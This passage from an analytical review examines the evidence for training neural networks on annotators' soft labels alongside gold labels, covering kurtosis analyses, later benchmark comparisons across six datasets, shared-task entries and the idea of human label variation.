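If soft labels help by making the network less rigid about ambiguous words, the gains should be mostly on those words. To check this, Fornaciari and colleagues divided the test items into four groups according to which of the two networks had classified them correctly, then compared how concentrated the annotators' votes were in each group.

Their measure was the kurtosis of the soft label, which is high when one class stands out from the rest. The paper does not print a formula, but its figures fit the usual one:

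$$\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_c (P(c)-\bar P)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_c (P(c)-\bar P)^2\right)^2}-3$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar P$ is the average probability, $1/K$. With twelve tags, the result is 7.09 if all annotators chose the same tag and 1.2 if they split evenly between two. The averages for tagging, with cross-entropy as the second loss, were:

| Which network was right | Average kurtosis |
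|---|---|
| Both | 6.614 |
| Only the multi-task network | 6.015 |
| Only the single-task network | 5.961 |
| Neither | 5.727 |

Words that were clear to people were also easier for both networks. The words that only the multi-task network got right were slightly less ambiguous than those that only the single-task network got right, which counts against the idea that the method helps most with ambiguity.

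Fornaciari and colleagues suggest that in ambiguous cases the soft labels give the network a "qualified hint" by steering it towards the classes that annotators thought most probable. Such a hint would be most useful when one tag is the clear favourite, which fits the direction of the difference. But five votes for the wrong tag give the same kurtosis as five for the right one, and in this dataset the majority is wrong for about a fifth of the words. Testing the explanation would require checking whether the favourite tag matched the gold tag for most of the words that only the multi-task network got right.

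The difference is also tiny, at 0.054, or about 6% of the distance between the top and bottom rows. The researchers found a difference in the same direction across tasks and losses, but it was significant in only two of the six combinations, tagging with cross-entropy and stemming with inverse KL. The results cover ten runs, so if the test counted the same word once per run, it treated repeated observations as independent and made the difference look more certain than it was.

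The stemming result has a more basic problem, because kurtosis computed this way can't measure how divided the annotators were about a stem. A yes-or-no soft label has only two probabilities, and they are always equally far from their average. If that distance is $d$, the fraction in the formula is $d^4/(d^2)^2 = 1$, so the kurtosis is −2 for both a 99–1 split and a 51–49 split. (It is undefined for an exact tie.) The significant result must come from another calculation or from how the software handled ties, and the paper does not give the stemming averages. Only one significant result can therefore be interpreted, for one loss on one task.

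### Overfitting and robustness

Fornaciari and colleagues inferred that the second task "mitigates overfitting" from higher test scores, without comparing them to training scores. Plank and colleagues had published such a comparison for their 2014 tagger, plotting its accuracy on the training data and on several test sets after each pass through the data.

The separate tweets provide some indirect evidence on whether the second output kept the tagger from learning quirks of its training tweets. If it did, the benefit should be at least as large on tweets from another source. The benefit was smaller with gold labels (at most 0.45 points, compared with about 0.9 in cross-validation) but larger with silver labels (0.68 to 1.35 points, compared with 0.60 to 0.78). The silver-label result fits the idea that the method mainly protects against noisy labels, but two sets of runs on 200 tweets are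 weak evidence.

These tweets are the paper's closest thing to a test of robustness. In machine learning, a model is usually called robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from the training data, whether by accident or because an attacker changed them. The separate tweets came from a different sample and had different annotators, but they were also in English and used the same 12 tags. Fornaciari and colleagues did not test the tagger on other kinds of text, text with added errors or adversarial examples. The word "robustness" appears only once in the body of their paper, in a remark that poor annotation affects it.

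The association between soft labels and robustness comes from other work. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) credits soft labels with improving robustness and cites the photograph experiments by Peterson and colleagues, who did test unfamiliar images and adversarial attacks. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) lists less overfitting and better generalization among the known benefits of training on soft labels. Both papers discuss soft labels in general. Peterson's networks made their predictions with the output trained on soft labels, but the 2021 network does not, so it can't be assumed to be as robust as they were.

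## Later tests and uptake of the method

The same six researchers tested the method more widely in their survey *Learning from Disagreement* (December 2021), which compares 17 ways of training on six datasets, including the original tagging data. They trained each network 30 times for tagging, entailment and LabelMe and ten times for the other three datasets, then averaged the scores.

### Accuracy on six datasets

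The survey's two-output network uses standard KL for the second loss. Its hard labels are gold labels, except in the information status task (deciding whether a phrase introduces something new). The training data for that task have no gold labels, so the researchers used single labels that MACE computed from the votes. The table's last column gives results for networks trained on soft labels alone, also with standard KL. All figures are accuracy in percent.

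| Dataset | Single label only | Two outputs | Soft labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter tagging | 89.08 | 90.11 | 79.96 |
| Medical relations | 84.88 | 85.42 | 75.53 |
| Entailment | 61.37 | 61.43 | 60.68 |
| LabelMe photographs | 97.18 | 96.82 | 84.73 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 65.57 | 62.33 | 66.58 |
| Information status | 92.90 | 92.95 | 92.86 |

Adding the second output significantly improved on single-label training only in tagging, where it removed about 9% of the errors. The gains were about five of 975 sentences for medical relations and half an item out of 800 for entailment. The two-output network was significantly less accurate on both photograph datasets. On CIFAR-10H it lost 3.24 points, or about 97 of 3,000 test images, which is larger than any of the gains.

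The one significant gain in accuracy is on the dataset for which the method was first developed. The result is solid, but the survey gives little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

The survey also offers evidence on whether a second output helps regardless of what it predicts. Uma and colleagues trained another two-output network whose second task was to predict only how far the annotators agreed, measured as the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label. On the tagging data it reached 89.26%, a gain of 0.18 points over gold labels alone, which was not significant. Predicting which tags people chose gained 1.03 points. This suggests that the content of the votes matters, though the comparison isn't a clean control. The agreement task predicts a single number and uses a different loss, so it may have had less influence on the shared layers.

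### How well the networks matched the annotators

Uma and colleagues also scored the networks against the annotators' soft labels, which they call soft evaluation. One of their measures was cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

| Dataset | Single label only | Two outputs | Soft labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter tagging | 3.346 | 1.382 | 1.279 |
| Medical relations | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.309 |
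| Entailment | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| LabelMe photographs | 5.159 | 1.642 | 1.638 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 2.607 | 4.032 | 1.109 |
| Information status | 0.297 | 0.618 | 0.265 |

Of the three methods, training on soft labels alone did best on every dataset. The two-output network beat single-label training on three datasets, two of them by a wide margin, and did worse on the other three. Its results were better on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. On that measure, it beat single-label training on every dataset except CIFAR-10H, and matched or beat training on soft labels alone on four of the six.

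These scores are hard to interpret because Uma and colleagues don't state which of the two outputs they compared with the votes. For LabelMe it must have been the soft-label output. The network's predictions matched the gold labels on 97% of the photographs, while the crowd's majority matched them on only 77%, so no single output could have been that close to both. But on CIFAR-10H, a soft-label output should have scored near the 1.109 of the network trained on soft labels alone. The score of 4.032 suggests that either the researchers scored the other output or training went badly.

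### Does the authors' explanation hold?

Uma and colleagues argue that soft labels help a network that also learns from gold labels when they add reliable information. This requires enough votes from good annotators and real diversity in those votes, which they measure by the average entropy of the soft labels. The tagging data have fairly high entropy (0.39). LabelMe has the highest (0.76), but its soft labels are unreliable because each photograph has only about 2.5 votes. The information status data have an entropy of only 0.09, and much of the original disagreement seems to have come from carelessness.

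CIFAR-10H is the hardest case for this account. It has about 51 votes per photograph, and the average annotator is right 95% of the time. Uma and colleagues argue that the votes are too accurate and uniform to be a useful supplement, because the soft labels mostly repeat what the network has already learned. The majority matches the gold label on 99% of the photographs, and the entropy is 0.07.

That would explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of three points, since a second target that nearly repeats the first should leave accuracy about where it was. The votes were also informative. Soft labels alone beat gold labels by a point on this dataset, and repeated labelling, the weighted copies that Jamison and Gurevych had tried, did so by almost three. Uma and colleagues call the result surprising. Chance is an unlikely cause, because accuracy in the soft-label runs had a standard deviation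 of only about one point.

The second loss may have disrupted training. Two nearly identical losses roughly double the gradients in the shared layers. The tagger used Adam, which rescales its updates and so cancels most of this effect. The survey doesn't name the optimizer for CIFAR-10H, but the learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times the tagger's and typical of plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its updates. If this is the cause, weighting the two losses might have prevented the damage. Nobody has tested this in the work discussed here.

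The explanation also fits the tagging data less well than it first appears. The heavily annotated tutorial words inflate both figures that Uma and colleagues cite, an average of 16 votes per word and high annotator accuracy. Nouns account for 80% of all judgments, and on them annotators match the experts 98% of the time. On the remaining 72% of words they match 69% of the time. The typical item has more votes in the medical and entailment datasets (medians of 15 and 10) than in the tagging data (five), yet neither dataset showed a significant gain. But each has under 1,000 items, against 14,000 words for tagging, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Only one of the six datasets showed a significant gain, and they differ in size, number of classes and type of disagreement, so it is impossible to tell which condition matters.

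### An independent comparison

Much of the later work on training with annotators' votes grew out of Learning with Disagreements, a series of shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same data. Four of the paper's six authors co-wrote the report on the first task, in 2021. The 2023 edition used tweets and chatbot conversations that people had labelled for hate speech, misogyny, abuse or offensiveness. The organizers scored systems by F1 on the hard labels and by cross-entropy against the vote distribution, and gave priority to cross-entropy.

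One 2023 entry, by Dennis Grötzinger, Simon Heuschkel and Matthias Drews, was essentially the 2021 design in its silver-label form, with a shared encoder and two outputs, one for the vote shares and one for the majority vote. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) included the 2021 method in the largest comparison so far by researchers outside the original group.

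A later study compared 14 training methods on six datasets, including legal problems that practising lawyers had sorted into areas of law and sentence pairs with 100 entailment judgments each. The models were RoBERTa and TwHIN-BERT, with about 100 million parameters each, and LLaMA 3, with 8 billion. Each combination of method, dataset and model was trained three times and scored on six measures, two based on the majority label and four on the full distribution of votes.

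Kurniawan and colleagues ranked 13 methods against a majority-vote baseline, and the two-output method came seventh. The two simplest methods, repeated labelling and training on vote shares with cross-entropy, took the top two places. Each clearly beat the baseline in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Training on vote shares also needs only one output and one loss.

In Kurniawan and colleagues' tests, training a network to predict the majority vote as well did not, on average, help it predict the vote distribution. This counts against the two-output design as a way to predict vote distributions, but it isn't a direct test of the 2021 claim. Kurniawan and colleagues scored only the soft-label output, even for accuracy, whereas the 2021 network made its predictions with the hard-label output. Their hard labels were also majority votes, which follow from the vote shares, so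 the extra task gave the network no new information, unlike in the original gold-label experiments.

The method did better in a smaller experiment with human judges. Eighteen lawyers saw pairs of predictions for the same legal problem and chose the more accurate, making about 1,200 judgments. From these, Kurniawan and colleagues ranked the two-output method fourth of 13 with RoBERTa and second with LLaMA, where only training on vote shares did better. Repeated labelling came sixth and eighth. Each pair of methods received only about eight judgments per model, all on one dataset, and Kurniawan and colleagues advise caution. With LLaMA, however, none of the six automatic measures correlated significantly with the lawyers' preferences, so the method's middling result on those measures isn't conclusive either.

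The comparison also suggests that larger models gain less accuracy from soft labels. With LLaMA, training on vote shares clearly beat majority-vote training in 22 of 24 cases on the measures based on the full distribution, but in only six of 12 on the two measures based on the majority label. The second result is probably more relevant, since the original aim was to improve accuracy on single labels. However, it comes from networks with one output, and Kurniawan and colleagues did not test a two-output LLaMA with expert gold labels.

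They also found that repeated labelling did better than vote shares with LLaMA on two of the datasets, even when the model trained longer on vote shares. Repeated labelling presents one vote at a time, and they conjecture that a large model benefits from this flexibility. It takes much more computation, because 100 votes per item make the training set 100 times larger.

### Adaptations and looser citations

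*Solving Label Variation in Scientific Information Extraction via Multi-Task Learning* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to finding technical terms, and the relations between them, in scientific abstracts. Two published datasets share 307 abstracts but follow different annotation guidelines, so one has 1,087 relations in these abstracts and the other 2,476. The researchers gave their network a separate output for each dataset's labels and then added soft labels as auxiliary targets.

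Pham and colleagues set these soft labels by hand rather than taking them from vote distributions. They gave the labelled relation a probability of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6, depending on how well the two datasets agreed, and divided the rest equally among the other four relations. When the datasets named different relations, the one not used as the label got the same share as the other three, so the soft labels encode how doubtful a label is but not what the alternative might be. This is in effect label smoothing with ε at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

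They trained on the shared abstracts and tested on the rest of each dataset. Networks with one output that learned from both sets of labels reached an average F1 of at most 25.52%. Separate outputs raised this to 30.17%, and soft labels to 31.02%. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the two guidelines apart. Training one network per dataset and testing each on its own kind of labels would have averaged 30.6%.

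Pham and colleagues also compared loss functions on one of the datasets. F1 was 38.60% without soft labels, 39.66% with standard KL, 39.65% with inverse KL and 38.36% with cross-entropy. Standard KL and cross-entropy are equivalent losses, so the 1.30-point gap between them must again come from implementation or chance. That gap is larger than the largest gain from soft labels, which was 1.06 points.

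Pham and colleagues, among others, cite the 2021 paper for the claim that soft labels can make a model more robust. Their own best evidence is a test on a third dataset, where F1 for finding terms rose from 43.31% to 44.37% with separate outputs and to 44.64% with soft labels. They averaged five runs but reported no significance tests.

Other researchers cite the 2021 paper for multi-task learning in general. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, cited it as evidence that multi-task models can beat single-task ones. But their shared-task entry had one output per annotator and none for the vote distribution. It did worse than their single-task network on all four datasets, by both F1 and cross-entropy. One likely reason is that more than 800 people had labelled the offensiveness data, with only five votes per tweet, so most outputs had very little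 training data. A single output for the vote distribution avoids this problem, so the result doesn't count against the 2021 method.

### From disagreement to human label variation

Fornaciari and colleagues kept the gold label partly because they knew of no easily understood score for a predicted distribution. That reason has since weakened. Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, which they adapted from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch can be part land and part water. For each item, it adds up the overlap between the annotators' distribution and the model's:

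$$\text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c \min\big(P_i(c),\,q_i(c)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items. If annotators split 0.6 to 0.4 over "stone", a model that predicts the same split scores 1, and one that gives "noun" a probability of 0.99 scores 0.61. When every distribution is one-hot, the formula gives ordinary accuracy. Soft accuracy is also stricter than a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. If annotators split evenly and the model predicts 0.2 and 0.8, soft accuracy is 0.7, while the Jensen-Shannon score is above 0.9.

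Barbara Plank, one of the six authors, introduced the term "human label variation" in the 2022 position paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views can't all be right. Plank argued that genuine variation affects every stage of machine learning. It is missing from datasets that contain only aggregated labels, models trained on those labels learn to ignore it, and any answer other than the accepted one is counted as a mistake when accuracy is measured.

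Plank also suggested that varied labels might reduce the amount of data needed. Pham and colleagues found some support for this. When they cut their training set from 1,400 sentences to 1,100, a network trained on one dataset's labels quickly got worse, while their multi-task network hardly changed. Below about 1,000 sentences, both declined at a similar rate. But each sentence in the multi-task training set had been annotated for two datasets, so fewer sentences did not mean less annotation work.

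Soft-label multi-task learning does only part of what Plank argues for. It uses the variation in annotators' labels during training, but not in its predictions or in the way Fornaciari and colleagues scored them.
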